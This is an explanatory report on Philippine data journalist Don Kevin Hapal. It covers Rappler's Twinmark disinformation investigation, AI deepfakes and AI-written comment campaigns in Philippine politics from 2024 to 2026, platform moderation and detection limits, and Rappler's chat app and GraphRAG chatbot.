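# Don Kevin Hapal on AI-driven disinformation in Philippine politics

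## Hapal's work at Rappler and the Facebook networks he investigated

Don Kevin Hapal is a Philippine data journalist. He entered the field at Rappler, a Philippine news site, by investigating political propaganda on Facebook, and he now builds AI tools for newsrooms and for public consultation. Much of his work concerns disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) and influence operations (organised efforts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them or how many people take part).

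According to Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal*, he started as a digital communications specialist, then led the site's section for overseas Filipinos, and later became head of data and innovation. Beyond reporting, his team of analysts helps Rappler and its partners plan marketing campaigns and find audiences. By April 2024 he also headed Rappler's AI cluster. In February 2026 Wesleyan University-Philippines gave his title as head of data and innovation at The Nerve, a digital forensics consultancy that grew out of Rappler's investigations.

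### Facebook, Duterte and Marcos

According to the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*, nearly 97% of Filipinos on the internet used Facebook around 2017. In the DW Akademie interview *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, Hapal said newsrooms were "often overly dependent" on such platforms and that Rappler's traffic from Facebook had fallen significantly within a year.

Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 with the help of a social media campaign. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* cites an Oxford Internet Institute estimate that this campaign cost $200,000. In office, he gave government posts to his leading propagandists. Mocha Uson, a former dancer whose Facebook account had five million followers, became an assistant secretary in the presidential communications office.

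Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the late dictator, succeeded Duterte in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as his vice president. The two families then fell out. In March 2025 the Marcos government arrested the elder Duterte on a warrant from the International Criminal Court and sent him to The Hague, two months before midterm elections in which each camp took five of the twelve Senate seats at stake. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. The charges include 84 murders and two attempted murders and cover his years as mayor of Davao City as well as his presidency, according to Corder's *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial* (2026).

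The arrest set off a wave of disinformation, some of it made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is sound, an image or video that AI has created or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Plenty of the material was cruder. Old photographs of protests abroad circulated as pictures of rallies for Duterte. These are cheapfakes, misleading edits made without AI, such as a cut, a false caption or a reused clip. The network at the centre of Hapal's best-known investigation used no generative AI and relied on copying, cheap labour and a great many Facebook pages.

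### Trending News Portal

Rappler counted the links on Uson's page and found 555 to a single site, Trending News Portal, far more than to mainstream media and government websites combined. In December 2017, it followed up with three stories on the portal and its owner, Twinmark Media Enterprises.

For the opening story, Rappler's reporters scraped the headlines from the portal's Facebook page and counted the most common words year by year. In its first two years, 2014 and 2015, the site mostly posted celebrity gossip and viral videos. Stories about Duterte appeared in March 2016, during the campaign, and he became its top subject in April, the month Uson began sharing its stories. Reactions, comments and shares on the page rose fivefold between 2015 and 2016. Rappler left open whether the turn to politics was deliberate, and the growth may have been due as much to the election as to any plan.

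Some of the stories were false. In June 2016 the portal published what it presented as wedding photos of Leni Robredo, the liberal politician who later ran against Marcos, and an alleged "leftist" first husband. The picture came from a stranger who had posted it for his parents' anniversary. According to another headline, Leila de Lima, a senator targeted by Duterte's supporters, had begged an arrested army officer to keep quiet about her part in the prison drug trade, but the article reported only that she had visited him. Not all of the errors were political. A video of airline crew going through passengers' luggage, which many viewers took to show a Philippine airport, came from Phuket, Thailand.

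The timing of Facebook posts suggested that the portal was part of a network. At exactly 2:30 am on 29 May 2017, the portal's own page and two pages for supporters of Ronald dela Rosa and Alan Peter Cayetano, politicians close to Duterte, posted the same article with the same caption. Rappler called it "organically impossible" for separate administrators to do this, and concluded that the pages were connected or had the same managers. The reporters found identical posts made within a minute or less of each other going back to 2014, too long a pattern to be coincidence. The portal's page had 3.7 million followers, and a fan page for a YouTube couple, one of several pages that regularly boosted its stories, had 8.2 million.

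The portal also hid its past activity by repeatedly moving to new web addresses and shutting the old ones, blocking the Internet Archive from saving copies, and deleting many of its political posts from 2015 and 2016.

### How Twinmark worked

Three brothers, Fernando, Ken and Mark Hicban, ran the company from an office in the Ortigas business district of Metro Manila. A former writer described the production line to Rappler for the second story in the series:

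1. A "social media team" searched the internet for news reports and posts that were already spreading, and loaded the links into a content management system.
2. Writers picked up the links and rewrote them. A team of four had to turn out 25 stories a day.
3. Editors fixed the grammar and the format. Almost nobody checked a fact at any stage, and none of the writers had a background in journalism.
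4. Another team pushed the finished stories out through the company's social media accounts.

Twinmark then multiplied the audience for its articles, as an employee explained to the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN in *Twinmark Media earned millions of dollars before Facebook takedown* (De Guzman, 2019). Each site passed an article to ten or more pages, and each page passed it to ten or more others. Influencers reposted it for a fee. A "head troll" went round computer shops offering to pay customers' user fees in exchange for likes, shares and comments. When Facebook began to act against posts containing certain keywords, staff edited out those words and carried on.

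All of this brought in advertising money. Facebook paid publishers for adverts in Instant Articles, a feature that opened stories inside Facebook. Using material from insiders, ABS-CBN's data team put Twinmark's income from this source at over $1.5 million, or P80 million, between May and December 2017. Company ledgers also listed nearly $3 million for 2014 to 2017 from Google's AdSense programme, which places adverts on websites. Facebook confirmed that it had paid Twinmark but did not confirm the amount, and Google neither confirmed nor denied the AdSense figure. Politicians also paid for online buzz about themselves, but the insiders could not say how much.

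Twinmark employed 50 to 60 people, and a full-time writer earned about P16,000 a month. Sixty people on that wage would cost just under P1 million a month, and by ABS-CBN's figures, Facebook alone was paying Twinmark about ten times that. Influencers took a large cut, tens of millions of pesos according to documents that ABS-CBN did not independently verify. Accuracy would have added costs without bringing in revenue. Employees insisted that the owners cared about money, never about swaying opinion. That may well have been the motive, but it made little difference to readers who saw the Robredo photograph.

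Rappler also traced the network through its advertising accounts. Each AdSense account has a code that appears in the source of every web page it earns from, so two sites with the same code earn money for the same account. Rappler found ten more sites that shared a code with two known Twinmark sites. Two bloggers, Alvin and Noemi Nieto, had already done part of this work in October 2017, when they ran the same search on netcitizen.co, another site that Uson often shared.

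### The ban, and who can claim it

Facebook banned Twinmark on 11 January 2019. In *Banning Twinmark Media Enterprises in the Philippines from Facebook*, Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, listed 220 Facebook pages, 73 Facebook accounts and 29 Instagram accounts. Rappler gives the same numbers in its biography of Hapal for a takedown it credits to "one of his investigative pieces", so it must mean this case. Its description of the audience as "a combined following of 43 million users" is slightly less precise. Gleicher's figure was about 43 million accounts that followed at least one of the Facebook pages, which excludes Instagram followers and counts each account once, even if it followed several pages.

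Facebook banned Twinmark for its conduct, whereas most content moderation (finding, labelling, limiting or removing posts that break a platform's rules) starts from what a post contains. Twinmark had broken Facebook's policies on misrepresentation and spam. It used fake accounts, steered people to pages filled with adverts, sold access to Facebook pages, and engaged in what Facebook calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which here meant running many pages together while hiding who controlled them. Some pages had built up a large following under one name and then switched to another name and subject. Gleicher told Rappler that some of the content in the samples did not look like a violation, and that Facebook had not tried to establish any motive beyond the financial one. The false stories about Robredo and de Lima therefore played no part in the decision, and a publisher that ran them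 openly, from one page under its own name, would not have broken these rules.

Rappler's series plausibly led to the ban, since Facebook had every reason to read an exposé by one of its own fact-checking partners, but nobody has documented the link. Facebook's inquiry began in November 2018, eleven months after the series. Gleicher did not mention Rappler in his statement, and said the inquiry began after Facebook learned that Twinmark was selling administrator rights to its pages. The first two stories in the series cover the synchronised posting, the owners and the advertising codes, but not such sales. Rappler's own news report on the ban notes only that the series came first. The claim that the series led to the ban comes from the biography, and DW Akademie repeats it. Hapal had a part in the Rappler investigation, though the biography does not identify which piece was his, and the later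 ban bore out the investigation's main finding.

Late in 2020 Rappler reported that Twinmark sites had been active on Facebook again less than a month after the takedown. Using Sharktank, its database of public Facebook posts, and again the advertising codes, it traced more than two dozen websites and over 30 pages that promoted them. Facebook had removed the pages Twinmark owned, so the company now relied mostly on pages it rented. Internal documents showed that Twinmark had been renting pages for years. One operator started at P9,000 a month for a single page in 2017, and another received as much as P90,000 a month. Rappler also found celebrities earning hundreds of thousands of pesos or more for sharing questionable content. Facebook took down some of the revived pages after Rappler asked about them.

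### What Hapal has on record

The Twinmark series is part of a longer run of team investigations. Hapal said before the 2022 election that Rappler had studied disinformation since 2015 and had set up a digital forensics team the previous year. In that period, the site's data and research staff analysed a burst of Twitter abuse against its chief executive, Maria Ressa, and traced it to newly created accounts in a network that promoted Marcos. Twitter eventually removed more than 300 accounts. Hapal's recorded part in the team's work is a statement to readers about why it mattered.

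His signed journalism is much harder to identify. An author page at Davao Today, a regional news site, credits him with 3,209 articles, a surprisingly high number for someone with a full-time job elsewhere. The article shown there, a fact check from August 2022, is written on behalf of Bulatlat, a different outlet. The account is most likely mislabelled, so the number is not a reliable measure of what he has written.

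From 2023 his public record consists of projects, talks and interviews, almost all about AI. That year he, Gilian Uy and Matthew Yuching represented Rappler in an international contest for AI in journalism, where their project TLDR, a spin-off brand for experiments with AI, was one of five finalists. In 2024 he spoke at a media conference in Manila, and the East-West Center named him among the experts there who saw AI as useful for data analysis. He also sat on a panel about AI tools for newsrooms at the World Congress of the International Press Institute (IPI). He states his views most fully in the DW Akademie interview, which deals mainly with Rappler's chatbot, chat app and AI-moderated discussions. In February 2026 he and Gemma Mendoza, who heads Rappler's work against disinformation, led a one-day workshop on generative AI, where the 15 participants practised writing prompts and checking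 the output for errors and bias.

Nearly all of Hapal's public statements since 2023 have been about generative AI, but none of the investigations that made his reputation were. He has seldom discussed AI and disinformation together. No signed article by him on AI-made disinformation has been found, and the DW Akademie interview mentions disinformation only once, as a reason for building a reliable chatbot. He came closest to combining the subjects on 3 April 2024, in a talk to more than 300 student journalists and their advisers at Visayas State University. He covered the threats that generative AI poses to journalists and to the wider supply of information, along with its opportunities. Rappler's newsletter about the day reports this but does not list the threats.

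## How AI-generated content was used in Philippine politics, 2024 to 2026

Hapal has no statement on record about deepfakes in elections. His talk to student journalists came a few weeks before the fake recording of President Marcos that alarmed the government.

In a statement to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, Hapal's employer, Rappler (2025), argued that Meta should remove a manipulated video and the rest of the "inauthentic and organized campaign" it belonged to. Rappler accepted that Duterte still had genuine supporters after his arrest, but saw the large volume of fake content in his favour as a sign of intent to manipulate opinion. On this view, the problem is people who organise deception, and AI is one of their tools. Michel Andre del Rosario, of the Center for Information Resilience and Integrity Studies, said in Pinasshaker's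 *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (2026) that AI tools let small operations carry out high-impact disinformation.

The view fits the Twinmark case well, because Twinmark's writers reworded other people's posts, which a chatbot could now do. The view is harder to reconcile with some of the AI content that circulated from 2024 onwards.

### Imitating a leader

In an April 2024 YouTube video, a voice that sounded like Marcos told the armed forces to prepare to retaliate against a neighbour in the West Philippine Sea, the Philippine name for waters the country disputes with China. In *When the deepfake of the president tried to start a war*, Jeffrey Dy, then an undersecretary for information and communications technology, told the broadcaster Howie Severino how officials dealt with the video.

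One weekend, government monitors found a vlogger discussing the recording. Dy, an undersecretary, said the voice was an imperfect copy of the president's but good enough to fool anyone who knew him only from the news. Dy did not dismiss the recording at once, because he did not hear about everything that happened in the palace and the order might have been real. He called the Presidential Communications Office, which denied it, and then the National Security Council, which also thought it was false. The communications office issued a public denial. YouTube closed the channel within 24 hours and used automated detection to make copies private as they reappeared. Dy estimated that the government's delay was half a day at most.

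Dy judged the response a success because people who looked for the video after it made the news could not find it. But he was assessing his own department's work, and those failed searches show little about how many people had already heard it. Severino worried that the public might disbelieve the president's next urgent statement even if it were genuine.

Nobody has publicly shown who made the recording. Dy said investigators had persons of interest, but warned that finding the account that posted a file is much easier than finding the person who created it. The case is therefore not evidence for or against an organised campaign. It suggests, however, that AI does more than lower the price of disinformation. An editor with ordinary software can only rearrange what the president has said, and none of his speeches contained an order to attack. Without voice cloning, faking one would have taken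 a gifted impersonator.

A fake video of Marcos taking drugs, also from 2024, is easier to trace. According to DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), the story began with actors inside the Philippines. Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts, then spread the video on X and YouTube. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) also cites work by the news site PressOne.PH, which tracked more than 200 accounts that attacked Marcos and defended Sara Duterte between late 2024 and mid-2025. The accounts' most aggressive effort used the same video. This fake did serve an organised campaign, which continued long after fact-checkers had debunked the video.

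### Inventing ordinary citizens

The House of Representatives impeached Sara Duterte in February 2025. On 10 June, the Senate convened to try the case and sent it back within hours. Days later, a video spread of two schoolboys calling the impeachment politically motivated and an example of selective justice.

Both boys were AI-generated. The caption included the hashtag #AI, and the picture carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, but Senator Ronald dela Rosa and the vice president's brother Sebastian still shared it. Dela Rosa's caption praised the children for understanding events and told "yellows" (liberals) and communists to listen to them.

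When critics pointed out the watermark, he replied that the children had a point or, if the video was AI, its maker did. The vice president also defended the sharing, saying she saw nothing wrong with AI videos in her favour as long as nobody made a business of them (Chi, 2025, *Sara Duterte sees 'no problem' with using AI to generate support*).

Dela Rosa's defence would work for a written argument, which can be judged by its reasons. But a street interview also serves as evidence that somebody holds the opinion, and his own caption relied on that. The vice president's distinction is hard to apply in practice because viewers usually cannot tell a paid supporter from an unpaid one. Chi set the distinction against a 2023 study by the media organisation Internews, which found that influencers in the 2022 election who called themselves volunteers still earned money from their political posts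 through platforms' creator programmes.

Her opponents used the same technique in another viral video, in which an AI-generated elderly woman argued for the impeachment. Fortune reported that its creator, Bernard Senocip, told AFP such characters let people express opinions while avoiding criticism. The person behind the schoolboys said the views came from real students. Even if that is true, viewers couldn't know how many students held those views or who had chosen which views to present.

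None of these videos attributed invented words to a real person, though many reports called them deepfakes. They also fit poorly with the idea of organised deception, as there is no record of a hidden network in either case. Individuals appear to have made them, at least one under his own name, and a senator and a mayor openly brought the schoolboys video to a larger audience.

Organisations had been creating fake citizens by other means. PCIJ recounts how Rappler used internal documents to expose a ₱3.7 million pro-Beijing operation whose fake accounts posed as teachers, government employees and construction workers. Those accounts needed a firm with a budget to build and run them, whereas one person with a video generator can produce a convincing fake citizen. That supports the claim about cost, but it also makes the organisation less necessary.

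### Writing comments in bulk

Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Makati, Metro Manila, provides the clearest Philippine example of AI use in a commercial influence operation. According to OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025), operators using ChatGPT accounts connected to the company first had the chatbot analyse social media posts about political events, particularly those involving Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for batches of comments on each theme, typically of ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English.

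Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the ChatGPT-written comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. On Facebook, the comments appeared under mainstream outlets' news reports. Most praised Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte, and some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. The operators also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the campaign that included statistics.

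OpenAI could see what the operators typed, so its account of how they worked is unusually reliable. It did not identify a client, and nothing it published shows that Marcos or his government paid for the work. Comm&Sense had not answered the Philippine Daily Inquirer's questions when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. Sara Duterte said other firms were running paid campaigns against her family, but did not name them.

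The comments ran into the thousands, but most of those OpenAI found drew no likes, replies or shares, and none drew more than single-digit numbers. The Comm&Sense operators could produce comments easily but were no closer to getting people to read them. OpenAI's findings therefore don't match Del Rosario's description of a small operation with a high impact. In Rappler's early research, by contrast, staff spent three months tracing 26 fake Facebook accounts by hand and found that they had influenced up to three million users, according to the Government of Canada. The two results are not directly comparable, because Rappler estimated an audience and OpenAI counted reactions.

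However, comments can help a video spread even if no one reads or likes them. Later in 2025, Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, identified a TikTok campaign around more than a dozen AI-generated videos in which senior politicians seemed to confess to corruption in flood control projects. PCIJ explains that thousands of throwaway comments led TikTok's recommendation system to treat the videos as popular and show them to real users.

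AI makes organised deception harder to find as well as cheaper, because it can avoid the identical wording that investigators have depended on as a clue. On 11 March 2025, the day of Duterte's arrest, about 200 seemingly unconnected Facebook accounts and pages described the arrest as a kidnapping in identical words, most of them within 12 hours. Philstar.com spotted them because the text matched, according to its report for Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine newsrooms and universities that checks election claims. Rappler had also caught Twinmark's pages through matching captions. A language model can word each comment differently with no extra effort. OpenAI had its own records of the accounts, which outside investigators do not have.

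### Deepfakes and cheapfakes in the 2025 campaign

Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, reviewed the altered material that Tsek.ph's partners had checked between 11 February and 10 May 2025, the campaign period for national posts in the midterm elections. They found 35 distinct altered claims. Eleven were likely deepfakes, of which ten had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video. The other 24 were cheapfakes.

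One deepfake showed the First Lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, dancing for Duterte's Senate candidates. It was made from a picture she had posted of herself in Rome. Another showed Sara Duterte giving a speech in Mandarin. A third showed left-wing party nominees dancing and labelled them recruiters for the New People's Army, the communist guerrilla force. Some of the deepfakes in the count were unrelated to the election and used famous faces to promote products or financial scams. Dy had worried about a fake announcement, released at midnight before the polls opened, that a candidate was withdrawing. None of the examples that Gonzales and Chua describe took that form.

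AI was often unnecessary because cheapfakes could reuse real material. Vice Ganda, a popular television host, really had endorsed the Senate candidate Benhur Abalos. Editors reworked the clip into endorsements of 12 other Senate candidates. They only had to change the name, since the clip already had the host's face, voice and enthusiasm. A doctored image falsely showed Vico Sotto, the mayor of Pasig City, backing his own opponent.

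The count is a limited measure of the threat. It covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and it does not measure how many people saw each claim or whether it affected their votes. With only 35 cases, a few different decisions about what to check would have changed the proportions noticeably, and a deepfake that fooled everyone would not appear at all. The count does support the modest conclusion that AI had not displaced simpler methods among the fakes fact-checkers handled.

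Alexander Ramos, head of the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, gave a much higher figure before the election. He said the center received 200 to 300 deepfake incidents a day, according to ABS-CBN's *Deepfakes creating 'havoc' ahead of May polls*. Over the 89 days of the Tsek.ph count, that rate would give at least 17,800 incidents. However, incidents are not the same as distinct political claims, and a single clip can account for many incidents, so Ramos's figure doesn't show how many separate fakes voters encountered.

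AI has since become more prominent. In *‘He's coming home’*, Chua (2026) analysed 544 fact checks by seven news organisations about Duterte and his case at the International Criminal Court, from his transfer to The Hague in March 2025 to late November 2026. Fabricated quote cards and recycled videos dominated the first weeks. By the third quarter of 2026, 32% of the fact checks involved AI-generated or AI-edited images, sound or video.

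That probably represents a considerable rise from Tsek.ph's 11 out of 35, even though the shares look the same, because Tsek.ph's total included only altered media, while Chua's included every kind of false claim about the case. Her figure also covers still images. The share is much lower in Rappler's fact-checks on all subjects for the whole of 2025. Deepfakes made up 6.61% of these, or about 36 of 545, and typically advertised miracle cures, according to Rappler's *Engineered lies* (2025).

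The stories barely changed. Claims that Duterte was free or on his way home accounted for 86 of the fact checks in Chua's analysis and appeared every month, whether or not the court had acted. In September 2026, VERA Files' *Clip of Duterte seeking support for daughter VP Sara AI-MANIPULATED* (2026) debunked a clip in which he seemed to ask for help for his daughter, who was by then facing an impeachment trial. This use of AI to make new material for an old campaign largely fits Rappler's view.

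### Adverts, believers and bought accounts

Of Rappler's 545 fact-checks in 2025, 155 (28.44%) were about the Dutertes: 109 about the former president, 38 about the vice president and eight about the family as a whole. Marcos was the subject of 11.93%. At VERA Files, 118 of 329 political fact-checks were about the father or daughter, and most of those claims favoured them. The former president's arrest was one of the year's biggest stories and fact-checkers follow the news, so these shares cannot show which camp lied more.

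The Nerve found that networks of Duterte supporters used paid adverts and coordinated posting to portray him as a victim rather than a suspect. The adverts cost from under ₱100 to ₱8,999 and targeted an estimated audience of at least one million people. Rappler credits the findings to The Nerve as a group, so they cannot be attributed to Hapal himself, although he held a senior post there by February 2026.

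A human rights coalition quoted by GMA News went further and said the most expensive adverts had reached over a million viewers. However, a target audience includes everyone who might see an advert, and the number who do see it can be far smaller. Advertising was already cheap, with or without AI. One pro-Duterte page spent between ₱1,000 and ₱1,499, about $17 to $26, on placing propaganda among entertainment and fan communities.

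Rappler's review of 2025 also complicates the position Rappler had put to the Oversight Board. Alongside The Nerve's findings, it describes a vast "organic network of real people" spreading lies they sincerely believe. The Influence Industry Project similarly describes pro-Duterte influence as part machinery and part organic support. AI-made pictures of statues honouring Duterte, which Rappler classes as deepfakes, became hugely popular, and The Nerve attributes this to a political culture that values emotion and entertainment over accuracy. An organiser may post such a picture first, but supporters who enjoy it can share it without instructions, so removing a coordinated network would not stop them.

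The two operations DFRLab documented in June 2026 were much closer to the organised kind. One accused left-wing student, labour and women's groups of links to the communist insurgency. The other was Spamouflage again. It filled the same groups' comment sections with attacks on Marcos and support for Sara Duterte. Both operations posted AI-generated images and formulaic comments from fake profiles.

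The accounts and pages used to post the AI-generated pictures exposed both operations. In the domestic one, DFRLab connected six pages because they had similar names, were created within two months of each other and were promoted by the same accounts. It linked them with moderate confidence to an army civil-military operations battalion or people affiliated with it. It found no proof that the armed forces had ordered the work, and could not rule out a private contractor. In the Chinese operation, two profiles had posted the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook accounts, a likely source of the network's accounts.

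## What platforms fail to catch, and the news spaces Hapal builds instead

Hapal's main complaint about the big platforms is about how news reaches readers. In the DW Akademie interview, he said that companies such as Facebook "have given up on working with newsrooms", so newsrooms have to bring their communities onto their own platforms. He also wanted a place where people could talk about the news "without all the toxicity, harassment and fear". The interview is undated, but he probably gave it before 28 September 2025, when other newsrooms first joined his chat platform, because he mentions their joining only as a hope.

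Hapal's phrase "given up" is too strong. Chua (2025) reports in *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools* that Meta's fact-checking programme was still running in the Philippines in June 2025, after the company had announced plans to end it in the United States. Google's News Initiative supports the grant scheme behind Hapal's latest project. His claim about money is better supported. He said some American news organisations have struck deals with technology companies, but in the Philippines the companies "are not interested". Rappler had many conversations with OpenAI during a joint project, but nothing concrete came of them.

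Two investigations by other Philippine newsrooms give more direct evidence of whether platforms are fit places for political discussion than Rappler's loss of Facebook traffic, which is a business problem.

### Facebook pages that earned money from fake tributes

In June 2026 the news site PressOne.PH published a two-part study of Facebook pages that posted AI-generated pictures and videos of the Dutertes. The reporters compared the pages' posting times, captions and engagement from the months after the former president's arrest into early 2026. Allauigan (2026) reported in *‘Babification, tribute art’* that nearly 130 items showed him and his daughter as cute toddlers. Another 77 posts presented AI images as real artworks honouring Duterte, supposedly made by ordinary Filipinos from coconut shells or by admirers in the Netherlands and Japan. One piece of "shell art", posted by a page called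 Duterte News Info on 5 May 2025, drew 290,000 likes.

Of 34 posts from that page, 31 carried a notice that the content was AI-generated and for entertainment. Allauigan treats the notice as a way to get around fact-checkers and moderators. It may be, but platforms also ask people who post AI content to disclose it. A moderator who checks only for disclosure would allow a post with this notice even if its caption insisted that the coconut shells were real.

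Facebook was apparently paying some of these pages. For the second part of the study, *Soft imagery, alternate realities*, Allauigan and his colleagues looked up the pages on a third-party website that checks whether creators earn money from platforms. It listed Duterte News Info and another large page, Bagong Pilipinas, as earning through Facebook's monetisation scheme. The listing is consistent with Facebook's rules, which let eligible creators earn from AI-generated images. A third page, Kwentong Bubwit, sold pillows of the toddler politicians and made sponsored videos for a nappy brand. These pages did not meet Sara Duterte's condition that nobody should make a business of AI videos in her favour.

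The evidence that one group ran the pages is weaker. Some posted identical images within minutes of each other, and two published similar coconut pictures three days apart. They also shared tags such as "Duterte 2028" and green heart emojis, which any supporter might use. Pages competing for the same advertising money would have good reason to copy each other's most popular pictures. By contrast, Twinmark's pages had posted the same captions at the same minute for years. PressOne.PH does not name an operator or give the total number of posts it examined.

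If the pages were independent and disclosed their use of AI, they may not have broken Facebook's rules. In that case, better detection would not help much, and Facebook would instead have to change what it pays for.

### A TikTok account and the 97% figure

The TikTok case is a clearer failure of enforcement. In November 2025, Chi and Chua examined an account called Gising Pampanga in *Inside the TikTok network boosting ‘confessions’ of flood control corruption*, published by Philstar.com. The account had posted 23 videos between January and September that year, targeting former House speaker Martin Romualdez, former congressman Aurelio Gonzales Jr. and their allies. Nine were deepfakes, fewer than some later accounts suggest. In the most viewed, Gonzales seemed to call himself the "flood control king of Pampanga". One video reached 1.7 million views. None of the nine carried the label that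 TikTok requires on realistic AI content.

Chi and Chua also analysed over 11,000 comments under the videos and found that 57.6% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Nearly 43% of all comments consisted only of emojis, often three crocodiles, a Philippine symbol for corrupt politicians. Genuinely angry viewers post crocodiles too, so a duplicate comment isn't necessarily inauthentic. If the emoji comments counted as duplicates, they could account for most of the 57.6%.

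At least 875 accounts commented on two or more of the videos, and one commented on 13. Under four videos, hundreds of comments arrived in bursts or within the same minute. Some commenters assured others that the deepfakes were real. Chi and Chua concluded that the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign to push the videos into users' recommendations, but they did not establish who ran it.

The account had disappeared by 5 November, shortly after Philstar.com asked TikTok about it. TikTok replied that it had permanently banned the account for breaking its rules on AI-generated content. Facebook did almost the reverse in 2019, when it punished Twinmark for coordination and ignored what the posts contained. In the reply as Chi and Chua report it, TikTok did not mention the commenting accounts, which could presumably now promote another channel.

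TikTok also said that, of the AI-generated content it removed for violations from April to June 2025, it took down 97% before any user reported it. The percentage covers only content that TikTok removed. If the company took down 1,000 AI videos, 970 of them before any user reported them, it could report 97% whether it had missed ten other videos or ten thousand. Any Gising Pampanga deepfake still online at the end of June had no effect on the figure.

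The figure also doesn't show how quickly TikTok acted. A video could collect a million views and still count as an early removal, as long as nobody had reported it. To estimate what it misses, TikTok would need to have people check a random sample of the videos on its platform, then work out what share of the AI videos that break its rules are still up. The company conceded that detecting AI-made media at scale remains "an industry-wide challenge".

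### What detection software can settle

Philippine fact-checkers use AI detectors as one kind of evidence among several. VERA Files' *Video, photos of protesters calling for Escudero’s resignation are AI-generated* (2025) is a typical case. The 52-second video, posted on Facebook on 4 June 2025, appeared to show crowds demanding that Senate president Francis Escudero resign for delaying Sara Duterte's impeachment trial. VERA Files sent the video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a group in India that examines suspected AI media for fact-checkers.

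The unit ran single frames through several detectors. One of them, Hive, gave a frame 40 seconds into the video a 98% confidence score. That score applied only to the frame, so it was not a 98% chance that the whole video was fake. The analysts also examined the footage themselves and saw hands and faces change shape and a man in uniform vanish except for part of his feet. The detector results matched what a careful viewer could already see, so the case doesn't show how well the detectors would work on a fake without such flaws.

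VERA Files published its verdict on 30 June, 26 days after the video appeared. By then the video and collages made from it had 274,000 views and 3,486 shares on Facebook. Meta had put an "AI info" label on the original post because its publisher disclosed the use of AI, but other publishers went on presenting the protests as real. Because the label depends on the publisher's honesty, it is easily lost when somebody else copies the file.

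Even a perfect detector would only show how an image or video was made. Real protesters had marched to the Senate the day before the fake appeared, calling for the impeachment to go ahead, so a reader who learned that the video was AI-generated might wrongly conclude that there had been no protest. A detector is also no use against cheapfakes such as genuine footage with a false caption. Hapal has no recorded position on detection software, but his projects give readers places to find material that journalists have already checked.

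### A chat app run by journalists

Rappler released its chat app, Rappler Communities, on 20 December 2023. The app uses Matrix, an open protocol (a shared set of technical rules) for sending messages between independent servers. As with email, people with accounts at different providers can write to each other, and no single company owns the network. Hapal told DW Akademie that the idea was to give people control over their own communication.

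A reader registers with details such as a name and an email address, then chooses chat rooms by subject. Journalists are in the rooms too. In Digital Content Next's *Rappler invests in community to support the future of news* (2024), Rappler's Pia Ranada described tagging members to tell them the newsroom was gathering readers' questions. AI checks messages around the clock against the community guidelines and flags possible violations. A human moderator reviews each flagged message and decides what to do. Rappler says the moderators are its journalists and other staff.

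The chat rooms remove some of the incentives that shaped the Facebook and TikTok cases, because they have no recommendation system that favours whatever gets the most reactions. A thousand crocodile emojis would not spread a video beyond the room where they were posted. Moderation differs less. Rappler and TikTok both combine automated detection with human reviewers, and on either one a bad post can stay up if the software misses it and no person notices. Rappler's staff have the advantage of far fewer messages to read, but there are no public figures on how many violations they miss.

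Rappler also promises more than the technology guarantees. Its chief executive, Maria Ressa, said in an interview carried by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that users could trust that the person they were talking to was real, but an email address does not prove that. The Rappler app's store listing advertises both machine moderation and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message. The encryption presumably applies to private conversations, since anyone can view the public rooms on the web and moderation software on a server cannot check text encrypted this way.

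### How the Rai chatbot finds an answer

The app also includes Rai, a chatbot that answers questions using Rappler's journalism. It is separate from an earlier AI moderator for group discussions that Rappler also called Rai. The chatbot uses a large language model, an AI system trained on text to write in ordinary language. Such models are useful for answering questions, but their answers sometimes include made-up facts. To reduce this risk, Rappler's software first looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

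Basic RAG usually searches for passages worded like the question. Rai uses GraphRAG, which adds a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and events and the relationships between them. Rappler built its graph of Philippine politics in 2022. The graph needed more than 50,000 profiles of candidates and places, according to *Powering Transparent Fact-Based Journalism At Scale*, a case study by Graphwise, which sells knowledge graph software.

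The difference matters for a question like "Why can the International Criminal Court try Duterte if the Philippines left the court?" In Hapal, in *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)*, an undated article, the Duterte case is the example of a story that makes no sense without its background. Rappler has not published Rai's exact sequence of operations, but a typical GraphRAG system would handle the question roughly like this:

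1. The software picks out the names in the question and finds them in the graph: Duterte, the Philippines and the court.
2. It follows the links between them. Duterte is accused before the court, a treaty called the Rome Statute created the court, and the Philippines belonged to that treaty from 2011 until its withdrawal took effect in 2019.
3. It collects the article passages attached to those links, including any on the dates of the alleged killings.
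4. It sends the passages and the question to the language model, which writes the answer: the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was still a member.

A search for similar wording might have returned only the latest courtroom reports, which could easily leave out the dates of membership. The graph leads to the treaty even though the question doesn't mention it.

Rai receives new Rappler articles every 15 minutes and gives sources for its answers, according to Rappler. The newsroom can swap one company's language model for another's, and it sends the model only the passages needed for each answer. Rappler's staff also vet databases for Rai to use, which may be why Hapal told DW Akademie that Rai draws "largely" on Rappler's website.

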